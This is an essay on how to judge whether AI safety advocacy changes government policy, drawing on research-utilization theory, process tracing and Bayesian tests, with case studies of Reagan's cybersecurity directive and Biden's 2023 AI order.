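# Measuring the influence of AI safety advocacy: when officials engage with a work and when policy changes

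## The stages between reading a report and changing a policy

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, especially the risks that the most capable models could lead to cyberattacks, help people make weapons, or escape human control. They work at think tanks, research nonprofits, consumer groups and campaign organisations. They publish reports and forecasts, brief legislators and organise open letters.

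A joint letter to the US Senate of 16 September 2026 gives a fair idea of who the advocates are and what they want. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) signed it alongside groups that focus on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and older groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than by the companies, mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. *Tell Congress*, an online petition from Design It For Us, also calls for auditors embedded in the companies and regulators with the power to block dangerous models.

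Some groups now put electoral pressure behind such requests. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). In October Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect organised opposition if they would not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A week later *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the wider surge in spending.

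Much advocacy still begins with a text that somebody hopes an official will read. In 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It would be premature to call that influence, because a lot has to happen between an official reading a text and a policy changing, and most of it may not happen.

### Seven stages of use

In 1980 the political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky set out seven stages that research can pass through on its way into government, which later scholars call a ladder. The middle column of the table follows the definitions in Shafer's *Defining Utilization*, and the right-hand column adds a sign of each stage that an observer of AI policy could look for.

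| Stage | What has happened | A possible sign in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | The official has received the report | An email or diary entry shows that it reached the office |
| Cognition | The official has read it | The official describes its argument in an interview |
| Reference | The report has changed the official's perspective | Speeches from before and after differ on a point the report argues |
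| Effort | The official uses the report to persuade others | The official assigns staff to turn it into a bill and win votes for it |
| Adoption | A governing body adopts one or more of its recommendations | A president signs an order that contains the recommendation |
| Implementation | Agencies build the recommendations into their operations | Auditors complete the first audit under a new law |
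| Impact | The problem itself has changed | Developers fix dangerous flaws that they would once have released |

*Engagement* means that an official reads, discusses, praises or cites a work, or meets its authors, without doing anything differently. It covers the stages of reception and cognition, and also reference if the official doesn't act on the new perspective. A *change of priorities* is a lasting shift in the time, staff, money or political effort that an official gives to an issue, short of a formal decision. It would appear at the effort stage, although one speech to a committee would probably not count as a lasting shift. A *policy change* belongs to the adoption stage and is a binding or operative decision that differs from what was in force before, such as a law, an order, a budget, an appointment or an instruction to staff.

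Reference is the stage most likely to mislead, because the word suggests a footnote, while Shafer's definition concerns a change of mind. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) turned the ladder into a questionnaire and used the same word for a citation in practitioners' reports and strategies, which is much easier to check. An official can cite a report without having changed her mind, or change her mind without citing it. So a footnote in a government paper is good evidence that somebody in the department knew of the work, but weak evidence about what anybody there thinks.

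The survey by Landry and colleagues also gives some idea of how much research stops at each stage. They asked 1,229 social scientists at Canadian universities what had become of their research over the previous five years. Of these, 361 (29%) rarely or never passed their results on to practitioners. Among the 868 who did, 800 thought that practitioners had read and understood the work, 630 reported citations, 534 reported efforts to adopt the results, 460 reported influence on decisions, and 412 (33% of the full sample) reported a practical application.

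Nearly half of the researchers who sent their results out reported that the results were applied, but that figure is surely too high as a guide to government. The researchers graded their own work, an answer of "sometimes" counted as success, and the users were practitioners and professionals of all kinds, few of whom worked near a cabinet. How receptive the researchers thought the users were predicted success at each of the first five stages, while designing the research around users' needs did not predict success at any stage. The link with receptivity should worry anyone who claims credit for a decision, because a receptive official might have acted without the report.

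### What officials use research for

A work can reach the later stages for reasons that have little to do with its contents. *Knowledge in process?* (de Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010), which reviewed this literature for a study of Dutch health policy, distinguishes instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

Use is *instrumental* when officials act on research in a specific, direct way to solve a problem they face. In Shafer's example, the George W. Bush administration asked the US National Academy of Sciences thirteen questions about climate change, got an answer to each, and then reorganised its climate programmes so that senior officials took part. Use is *conceptual* when research improves an official's understanding of a subject without leading to a particular decision. Use is *symbolic* when officials cite research to justify a position they hold for other reasons, or use a study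 in progress as an excuse for not acting yet.

The ladder leaves out symbolic use, as de Goede and colleagues observe, and this makes the signs in the table harder to interpret. Suppose a minister has already decided to set up an AI testing institute to attract investment, and then quotes a safety report at the launch. The minister has received the report and used it to persuade others, and the government has done something the report recommended, but the report made no difference to the decision. The political scientist Christina Boswell argues that the usual focus on problem-solving overlooks how valuable knowledge can be to politicians as a symbol. The scholarship collected in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) includes the judgement that officials more often use science to reinforce an existing opinion than to form a new one.

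Advocates still gain something when politicians cite their evidence in support of a decision it did not cause. The National Research Council's panel points out that once politicians argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore the evidence, and that over time this gives evidence a larger role in the debate.

The strongest defence of reports that never produce a law comes from Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of how governments use research. In a 1979 article she wrote that it takes "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to influence a decision directly. Somebody must have a decision pending and lack a piece of information, the research must supply it in time, and the person who reads it must be free to act on it. In most of government nobody has that freedom, and the National Research Council's panel describes decision-makers who depend on one another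 and have to build coalitions and accommodate other people's values before they can act. There are exceptions, such as the formulas that turn census results into seats in Congress, but the panel calls them uncommon. By one estimate the panel cites, programmes chosen on evidence of effectiveness received less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in 2011.

Weiss thought that ideas from many studies seep into officials' minds over the years and affect which problems they see and which options they consider. She called this enlightenment. In an earlier article, which Carrie Conaway quotes, Weiss wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems." For example, an official who once thought of AI as a matter of privacy and biased hiring software may come to see it as a security risk too. She may then draft different laws for the rest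 of her career, and it may be impossible to trace any one of them to a report.

Evidence suggests that measuring advocacy by counting laws would miss much of its influence. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials and found that instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of research all played a significant role in government agencies at the same time, with large differences between policy fields.

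Weiss was describing the slow effect of a great deal of research by many people, so her account supports the case for a whole body of AI safety work much better than the case for one report or one meeting. It also makes failure hard to detect. If no decision has to follow, an advocate can claim conceptual influence over any official who has read a report, and nothing would count against the claim. The advocate should at least be able to identify a question the official did not use to ask, or an option she had not been considering. Weiss also warned that many of the ideas that spread this way are partial, oversimplified or wrong, and that the result may be closer to "endarkenment".

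### How large a change

Decisions also differ in size, which affects how believable a claim of influence is. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993), a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, distinguishes between the goals of a policy, the instruments used to pursue them, and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve financial hardship among the elderly, the instrument might be an old-age pension, and the setting is how much it pays.

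A first-order change alters only a policy's settings. For example, if a government requires developers to report on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, raising or lowering that threshold would be a first-order change.

A second-order change introduces new policy instruments but keeps the existing goals. The signatories of the Senate letter want a change of this kind. American AI companies have voluntarily agreed to be open about their most advanced models, and the signatories want to add binding federal standards, which would be a quite different means to the same goal of safe models.

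A third-order change replaces the goals of a policy along with its instruments and settings. Hall's example is Britain's abandonment of Keynesian economic management for monetarism. AI policy has a close parallel. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts two summits in the same series, the "AI Safety Summit" that Britain hosted in November 2023 and the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in early 2025. In Paris, Vance announced, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." A summit agenda is not a policy, so this is evidence of new goals but not yet a full third-order change. However, a government whose goal shifts from containing AI to winning an AI race will tend to adopt different instruments before long.

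A report could move a threshold by giving officials a number they need and reasons for it. Hall expected third-order change, a change in a policy's goals, to work differently. People with rival views of what a policy is for tend to disagree about what the relevant facts are, so evidence alone cannot settle the matter. The outcome depends on who has authority, what resources each side has and whether the old policy has visibly failed. Hall also saw no reason to think that a series of small adjustments adds up to a change of goals. Weiss, in Shafer's summary, held that instrumental use mostly concerns small, low-level decisions. Together, these views imply a trade-off for advocates, since the influence that is easiest to prove will usually be influence over something minor.

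### Why priorities are hard to see

A change of priorities is harder to trace than a law, which has a text, a date and a recorded vote. An adviser may start spending two days a week on AI instead of one, or a minister may raise the subject in private with a foreign counterpart, and little of this reaches the public record. Asking the people involved is of limited help, because officials themselves probably cannot separate the ways in which they use what they know, as the National Research Council's panel notes. Their public statements are also weak evidence, since a politician can call AI an extinction risk in a speech without assigning any staff to it.

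Headcounts, budget lines and published diaries are better evidence, if they were recorded both before and after the report came out. The observer also has to wait to see whether the shift lasts. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, writes that policymakers' interest in AI safety has "waxed and waned dramatically". Only about fifteen months separated the two summits. Her possible explanations for the turn include changes of government, more urgent business elsewhere and a sharper sense of competition over AI. Forces like these can also increase interest, and when they do, an advocate whose report the minister happens to have at the time will look very influential.

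Waiting can also help advocates. Whittlestone advises them to draft proposals that have no chance today and keep them ready until an accident or a startling new capability makes politicians want them. Such a report might go unused for years and then supply half the text of a law, so it would be a mistake to judge it a failure after twelve months.

### Adoption and delivery

Even a signed order or an enacted law can end up having little effect. A new government may cancel it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Another level of government may also challenge it. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers inconsistent with its policy, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Two months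 later the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of those laws. Advocates who help pass a state law may therefore have to defend it in court and in Congress.

A policy may also survive but never be fully carried out. The Wilson Center's review of America's AI Action Plan, a list of 103 recommended actions that the White House published in July 2025, shows how common this is. The plan aims for American dominance in AI, not safety, though it includes some items that safety advocates care about. It is a favorable case for testing whether policies get carried out, because the government was working through its own list and no outsider had to persuade it.

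By 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on another nine, and the reviewers could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. "Completed" means less than it seems to, because it refers to an administrative output. Most of the evidence for the tally consists of guidance, requests for information, task forces, funding announcements and similar measures.

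Model testing is one of the areas that moved furthest up the ladder. It has reached implementation, with no visible impact so far. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, has published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it has also published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The reviewers found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure.

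Biosecurity policy has not got that far. A 2024 framework already requires federally funded life-science laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. The plan also called for enforcement mechanisms and a way for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. The reviewers found neither, although they acknowledge that some of the work may be secret.

Officials had chosen federal sites for data centres and opened funding competitions, but the reviewers found no completed data centre or delivered megawatt that they could attribute to the plan. The Department of Energy had identified 16 candidate sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out, so if one of them eventually has a working data centre, the plan may deserve only part of the credit.

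The administration may have acted on some recommendations that the reviewers could not verify, a year is a short time in which to build anything, and the tally counts a request for information as much as a new power line. Still, the overall pattern is believable. The reviewers found the record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where success depended on construction, money from Congress, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. The compulsory audits that the signatories of the Senate letter want belong with the harder cases, because even if Congress required them in a single sentence, someone would have to hire and pay the auditors and get them access to the models.

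## How to test a claim that a work changed a policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a policy is most likely to change when somebody brings together problems, proposals and politics before the opportunity passes. These three mostly develop separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a *focusing event*, a sudden event such as an accident that pushes an issue up the agenda. Specialists work out proposals, many of which go unused for years. Politics changes on its own schedule, with elections, swings in public mood and new people in office.

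A report on AI safety can supply a proposal and perhaps define the problem more clearly, but the people who write it seldom control the politics, so a report that matters will normally be one cause among several. A claim of *contribution* requires only this. *Attribution* is the stronger claim that the change would not have happened without the report, or would have happened at a different time or in a different form. To test attribution, an evaluator has to compare what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the report. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge, in *How we think about charity evaluation*, defines an action's impact as the difference between the world with the action and the world without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every method of testing a claim of influence is a way to estimate it more accurately.

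### Why credit is hard to assign

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at a large foundation, explains why advocacy is hard to evaluate, using the 2010 US health care law as an example. Advocates had worked towards the law for decades, through a failed attempt in the early 1990s and a series of state reforms. Foundations paid for research, coalition-building and grassroots campaigns, and some advocates encouraged television producers to write uninsured people into their stories. Academics at Dartmouth College showed how to contain costs while improving care, and organisers who were not focused on health care helped build support for a broad progressive agenda. Teles and Schmitt hold that no successful campaign is the work of a single organisation,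 though many groups will say they were decisive in a victory like this one.

The people who know most about a decision also have reasons to misdescribe it. A minister who gave way to a newspaper campaign would rather say that the evidence persuaded her. She may exaggerate the role of an advocate whose support she will need again, or play down the role of a group her voters dislike. Advocates depend on funders who want results, and Teles and Schmitt write that all advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance".

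Effects can also come very late, or somewhere other than where advocates sought them. The sociologist Verta Taylor found that the American women's movement had spent decades in what she called abeyance, surviving but with few visible results. Its later campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution failed, but by Teles and Schmitt's account it led the courts to grant much of what the amendment's supporters wanted. An evaluator who checked only whether the amendment had passed would have missed that effect and recorded the campaign as a complete failure.

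Luck can also explain a policy win. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, from the perspective of the person holding the gun. The advocate needs to have loaded a bullet, but the spin mostly determines when anything happens. A group can therefore win with a terrible strategy, and Teles thinks this is why people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

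Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should judge whole organisations over long periods, and should rely on evaluators who know the politics well enough to weigh unreliable sources, as an intelligence analyst does. This is sensible advice for deciding whom to fund, but it is less help in finding out whether one report changed one law. It also leaves a lot to the evaluator's instincts. *Assessing Advocacy*, a reply in the same magazine, defends a more structured approach. Its framework of nine conditions, from effective champions to favourable timing, is meant to complement expert judgement. The tests below are meant to do the same. They cannot prove influence, but they make it easier to see where a claim is weak.

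### How often anything changes

Before testing a particular claim, it helps to know how often lobbied policies change. Famous victories are a poor guide because bills that die of neglect are rarely written about. To avoid this bias, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, sampled organisations from US lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active the most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging from major ones, such as trade relations with China, to obscure ones, such as how much Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing homes. The researchers then followed each issue for about four years.

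Policy did not change on most of the 98 issues studied in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008). It was unchanged on 68 issues after the first two-year Congress and on 58 after the second. Of the other 40, 13 saw modest change and 27 saw significant change.

These figures can support an advocate's claim or undermine it. They show that change is hard to get, so an advocate who gets it has done something unusual. But the researchers also identified 2,221 prominent advocates, an average of 23 per issue, and about 40% of them were government officials. When policy did change, many people had been pushing for it, and each could point to a meeting, a memo or a report that came first. If four in ten issues see some change within four years, the chance that any one of them made the difference must be well below 40%.

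In one of Baumgartner's statistical models, a side that wanted to change policy had a 24% chance of success if the administration was not actively opposed and a 6% chance if it was, with everything else at typical values. A sympathetic administration, like the receptive users in the Canadian survey, is more likely both to praise an advocate's report and to do what the advocate wants, even if the report has no effect.

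The sample includes at least one case in which a report seems to have mattered. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the sulphur in petrol after a new report had shown that this would reduce harmful car emissions by much more than alternatives such as redesigning engines. Baumgartner and colleagues write that the scientific consensus behind the report left opponents, mainly oil refineries, struggling to find arguments. Even in this case, the report was not the only influence. Carmakers joined environmentalists in supporting the rule, and they had an obvious interest in having refiners change their product instead of having to redesign engines themselves.

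### Dates and texts

The easiest test is to put events in order. An evaluator finds out when the report began to circulate, when it reached the official's office, when somebody wrote the first draft of the policy, and when the government decided. If the first draft is older than the report, the report cannot have caused the government to start drafting, although it may have changed a later version.

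Dates are better evidence against a claim of influence than for one. Advocates know roughly when decisions are coming and publish just beforehand, so a report will often precede a decision that it did nothing to cause. Governments also announce decisions weeks or months after making them, so a report published before the announcement may still have come too late to affect the decision. A report published after the decision may still have influenced it, because authors often show drafts to officials long before publication.

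A second test is to compare texts. If a law and a report both call for "independent evaluation" of AI models, that is very weak evidence that the report influenced the law, since dozens of groups use the phrase. A shared odd numerical threshold, coined name or copied error is much stronger evidence, because two people are unlikely to invent it separately. Advocates therefore have a practical reason to give their proposals distinctive names.

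Even when a law's wording matches a report's exactly, the report may not be the source. The provision may have come from an official who was already drafting it, or both texts may draw on a third document, so the evaluator has to search older texts as well. Borrowed wording doesn't show that the report caused the law. A civil servant told to write a law by Friday may copy three paragraphs from a think tank's report to save time, in which case the report changed the law's wording but the law would have existed anyway. Persuasion can also work without leaving any shared wording, for instance when an official reads a report, becomes worried, and asks her staff for a plan.

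### Whom to believe

Witnesses can fill in what documents leave out. In its guidance on evaluating policy organisations, Founders Pledge ranks witnesses by how much they know and what they stand to gain. Well-informed people with a reason to play down the organisation's role, such as members of a rival group, rank first. Well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as civil servants or politicians who took part in the decision, rank second. The organisation's campaign partners rank third because they are well informed but have a reason to exaggerate. People who know less about what happened rank last.

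The order is a good starting point, but two of its assumptions are shaky. Rivals may exaggerate each other's influence instead of playing it down. For example, a company that opposes an AI law may overstate the influence of the advocates behind it to portray the law as the work of a small, well-funded clique. Politicians often have something to gain from the story they tell about their own decisions, so ranking them second by default seems generous. Teles and Schmitt add that groups competing for money may judge one another too harshly, while leaders who are friends may be too kind.

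Officials can be honest and still be wrong about why a policy changed. A vivid story is easier to remember than many briefings over time, and an official may sincerely name a report that impressed her when a budget deadline mattered more. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking an open question first ("Why did you take this up?") and mentioning the report only afterwards. If several officials name the report unprompted in separate interviews, that is far stronger evidence of its influence than if several agree that they remember it.

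### Comparing campaigns

Another approach is to look at a similar campaign that failed. Teles and Schmitt compare the health care law with the effort to pass a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited US carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The climate campaigners had worked for more than a decade. They had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a wide range of well-funded environmental groups behind one strategy, and substantial support from big business, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

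The health care and climate campaigns followed very similar plans, but only the health care campaign won a law. The climate campaign therefore makes it much harder to believe that patiently building a coalition wins laws, which someone who had studied only health care might have concluded. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", or perhaps how skilfully people carried out their plans.

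No two campaigns are similar enough for a reliable comparison. Health care and climate had different opponents, different costs and different priority in Congress. Timing also matters, because opponents learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once effective at showing mass support, but it became nearly useless once everybody did it. Comparing places instead of issues introduces bias, because advocates tend to campaign in the states or countries where they expect to win. Researchers can avoid that bias by randomly choosing which officials receive a piece of research, as some have done, but they can't rerun a single national decision to see what would have happened without the research.

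### Process tracing

*Process tracing* is the method best suited to a single decision. It means testing a causal claim about one case by checking for the traces that each rival explanation would have left. Suppose a minister praised a report in March and announced a testing law in June. The report may have persuaded her, she may have already decided on the law and used the report to justify it, or an accident in February may have prompted both the report and the law.

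Each of these explanations would have left different traces, which the evaluator then looks for. If the report persuaded her, drafts from before and after she read it should differ on the points it covers. If she wanted to justify her choice, her office probably looked for supportive studies after she made it. If the accident caused the change, officials who never saw the report should have moved in the same direction at about the same time.

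Traces differ in how much they can show. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two useful kinds of test. In a *hoop test*, the evaluator looks for something that must exist if the claim is true. If it is missing, the claim is nearly ruled out, but finding it adds little support. In a *smoking-gun test*, she looks for something that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding it nearly proves the claim, and the claim is barely weakened if she doesn't find it.

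Most real evidence falls in between. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each piece should change an opinion. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that 1,000 decisions each followed a report that recommended them, and that the report changed the decision in 100 cases. The *prior*, the probability before looking at any evidence, is then 10%. If a report changed an official's decision, he would very probably say that he had read it (a probability of 0.9), which gives 90 of the 100 cases. But officials also read, or claim to have read, plenty of reports that change nothing. If the probability that an official says he read such a report is 0.5, that gives another 450 of the remaining 900 cases. So 540 officials say that they read the report, and it changed the decision in only 90 of those cases. An official's statement that he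 read the report therefore raises the probability that it changed his decision from 10% to about 17%.

Suppose instead that the evaluator finds an internal memo in which a civil servant takes a distinctive provision from the report. If the report did change the decision, the probability of finding such a memo might be only 0.3, because often nobody writes one or nobody outside government ever sees it. That gives a memo in 30 of 100 cases. If the report changed nothing, the probability is perhaps 0.01, which gives a memo in 9 of 900 cases. The report was responsible in 30 of the 39 cases with a memo, or about 77%.

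| What the evaluator learns | Probability if the report changed the decision | Probability if it did not | New probability that it did, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official says he read it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% |
| The official does not say he read it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| A memo takes a distinctive provision from it | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% |
| A search finds no such memo | 0.7 | 0.99 | 7% |

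The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. The memo is 30 times as likely if the report mattered than if it didn't, while the official's statement is less than twice as likely. Even a sincere remark from an official is therefore rather weak evidence that a report mattered. Failing to find a memo lowers the probability that the report mattered only from 10% to about 7%, so an evaluator shouldn't give up after a failed search.

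The result depends heavily on how distinctive the provision is. If three other groups had already proposed it, the probability of finding it in a memo anyway might be 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the result would fall from 77% to 25%. So time spent searching older documents for the same idea may matter more than time spent finding the memo.

An evaluator can also easily count the same evidence twice. A department that copies from a report must have received it, so the official's statement adds little to the memo. Treating the two as independent would raise the probability to about 86%, which is too high. Similarly, five articles that retell one interview count as one piece of evidence.

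The evaluator makes up the numbers herself, and if she admires the report she will tend to choose generous ones. She can reduce this bias by writing down her estimates before she looks at the evidence, and by showing how the result changes with a sceptic's figures. The arithmetic can't correct the result if she has left out the true explanation, or if the documents that would settle the matter are still secret.

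### Dividing the credit

The counterfactual test can mislead even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose two think tanks, working separately, each send the government a report recommending the same testing law, and the law passes. If either report would have been enough, removing just one would not have changed the outcome. By the counterfactual test, then, neither report made a difference, even though the law would not have passed if both had been missing. This problem is called *overdetermination*, and it arises when several causes were each enough to produce the change.

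When either of two reports would have been enough to change a policy, their authors are unlikely to conclude that they achieved nothing. Each group can truthfully say that its own report was sufficient, and if both claim full credit, the claims add up to 200%. Totals can also exceed 100% when every contribution was necessary. If a law needed a report, a determined sponsor in parliament and a frightening accident, removing any one would have stopped it, so full credit could honestly be claimed for each. The totals are too high because each claim takes everybody else's work as given. A foundation that paid for both the report and the sponsor's adviser, and adds up its grantees' claims, will count the same law twice.

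The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way of dividing credit among causes so that the shares always add up to 100%. The method adds the causes one at a time, credits each with the difference it makes when added, and averages that credit over every possible order. If either of two reports would have been enough to get a law passed, whichever is added first gets all the credit and the other gets none, so each averages half. This divides credit fairly, but a funder should not use the shares to predict what her money will change. If she had declined to pay for one of the reports, the law would still have passed because of the other.

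In practice, the second report would rarely have been certain to produce the law by itself. If it had a 70% chance of doing so, the first report raised the chance of a law from 70% to 100%, and 30 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of its counterfactual effect. Process tracing alone would not produce this estimate, because even if an evaluator proved that the minister worked from the first report and never opened the second, the law might have passed without the first.

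Often, a policy would have been adopted later even without the report. The report then deserves credit only for bringing the policy forward. If a testing law took effect in January 2027 and would otherwise have done so in January 2029, the report deserves credit for two years of the law's effects. If testing under the law catches four serious flaws a year, that is eight flaws, however long the law stays in force. An evaluator who thinks it equally likely that the law would have come two years later or not at all can average the two cases. Over a ten-year period, the average of two years and ten years is six years of credit.

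This assumes that an early law is as good as a late one, which may be false. Teles and Schmitt warn that early victories can mobilise the opposition, and that politicians may think they have dealt with the problem once they pass a small law. A weak AI law in 2027 could therefore delay a strong one, and the interval would then count against the report.

### Reagan and WarGames

The well-known story of Ronald Reagan and *WarGames* shows how these tests work on real archival records. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computers of the US air defence command, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. He described the plot to a room of cabinet members and congressmen on 8 June, the date given in The Loop's *An oral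 history of how the movie ‘Wargames’ inspired Ronald Reagan’s cybersecurity policies* (2020), and then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen.

Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) writes that Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies, which ended 15 months later when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive set national policy on the security of telecommunications and computers.

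Many others have told the story since, but they add little evidence. MEL Magazine, The Loop, The War Zone and West Point's Modern War Institute all draw on Kaplan's work, directly or through one another, so they count as one source in a Bayesian update.

The evidence for the first step, that the film prompted Reagan's question, is strong. He summarised the film and then asked whether it could happen, and it is hard to see why he would have asked that question that week if he hadn't seen it. He also told a general to investigate. That instruction was a very small policy change, which one can attribute to the film with some confidence.

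It is much less certain that the question led to the directive, because the government had worried about the problem for years. President Carter's administration had issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in November 1977. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145* (1985), Warren Reed's testimony to Congress for the General Accounting Office (GAO), cites two more steps. The White House budget office made federal agencies responsible for computer security programmes in July 1978, and the GAO reported in April 1982 that federal information systems were highly vulnerable. The intelligence agencies also had a subcommittee on computer security. The minutes of its 154th meeting, in CIA's *Director of Central Intelligence Security Committee Computer Security Subcommittee* (1983), are dated 20 May 1983, two weeks before Reagan saw the film. Vessey answered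 Reagan's question in a week, which was hardly enough time to commission and digest a new study of the nation's computers, so somebody in the Pentagon probably knew the answer already.

The film's screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967. So part of what impressed Reagan was an expert's argument that had been available to the government for 16 years, and an evaluator could argue that Ware deserves some of the film's credit.

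An internal routing sheet of 7 September 1983, in CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes how work on the new directive began. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small working group to rewrite the 1977 directive. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question, and received a draft prepared by the National Security Agency (NSA). The sheet notes that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

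These dates fit Kaplan's account quite well. Reagan asked about computer break-ins in June, and by early September his staff were extending a telecommunications policy to cover computers. But neither the routing sheet nor the draft mentions the film, the president's question or Vessey's answer. This omission is only weak evidence against Kaplan, since officials rarely cite films in classified directives. Still, there are other good explanations for the revision. The signed text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens by noting that the traditional distinctions between telecommunications and computer systems had begun to disappear. That would have been a reason to update a 1977 policy even if Reagan had never seen the film. The NSA, which wrote the draft, also stood to gain a great deal of authority from it.

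Comparing the texts gives stronger evidence for the NSA's role than for the film's. The September 1983 draft already included a steering group under the president's national security adviser, an interagency committee below it, the secretary of defense as executive agent, and the director of the NSA running the daily work. The structure Reed described to Congress kept all of these, though the steering group had grown from four members to seven. The draft does cover "unauthorized electronic access", which the teenager in the film gains, but anybody writing about computer security in 1983 might have used those words.

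The events in between also fit poorly with the idea that the president drove the project. A CIA note of February 1984 records that the agency's deputy director had gotten computer security removed entirely from the draft. The NSA then wrote a new version that restored what the CIA had opposed. The CIA would probably have found it harder to remove computer security if everyone involved had understood it to be Reagan's personal request. Officials who had worked on the directive told Reed's office that getting it issued had been "an uphill struggle".

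The same episode shows how dates can mislead. In April 1984 a House subcommittee published a report that called for national policies on computer security, and five months later Reagan signed a directive that partly met several of its recommendations. Reed told the subcommittee's members that work on the directive had started before their report came out. An observer with only the two documents would not know this and would naturally credit the subcommittee.

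The film made Reagan ask a question, and that question may well have contributed by hastening the revision or helping to bring computers into it. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the United States would have had no such directive without *WarGames*, since at least three other pressures were pushing the same way. A memo from the summer of 1983 that gave the president's question as the reason for convening the working group would change this assessment considerably.

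The policy lasted only about three years in its original form, so any credit the film deserves for the NSA's civilian powers is limited to that period. In 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which confirmed that a civilian agency in the Commerce Department was responsible for unclassified, non-military government systems. The law limited the NSA to technical assistance on the civilian side, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

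### Biden and Mission: Impossible

Forty years later, a similar story circulated about Joe Biden. On 30 October 2023, he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that he had spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff told the AP that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

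The dates make it very unlikely that the film caused the order. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies and said it was developing an executive order. Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies in May and a group of outside experts in June. Even if he saw the film before its release, his staff had already been working on AI policy for months.

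The film could still have changed what went into the order, and comparing texts is a more useful way to test that. The companies' commitments in July already included testing models before release and sharing information about their risks with governments. The order's reporting requirement looks like a compulsory version of those promises, so the film isn't needed to explain it. Other parts of the order dealt with labelling AI-generated content. The film's AI forges images and voices, but the same aide said that Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice.

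The aide was well informed, and there is no reason to doubt his remark. But an aide would have been happy to tell reporters such a story on the day of a signing whether or not the film had changed any of the text. When evidence is about equally likely either way, Bayes' rule leaves the probability about where it was, and here it was already low. The aide also said only that Biden was worried beforehand and found more to worry about. He did not describe anything Biden then told his staff to do, whereas Reagan had sent a general to investigate.

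## Experiments that gave research to officials at random

Nobody can check what Reagan would have signed if he had missed the film, because there is no comparison group for a single person's decision. When hundreds of officials face the same choice, researchers can give a piece of research to some of them at random and compare them with the rest. If the groups are large enough, they will differ on average only in whether they received the research, so the officials who didn't receive it show what the others would have done without it.

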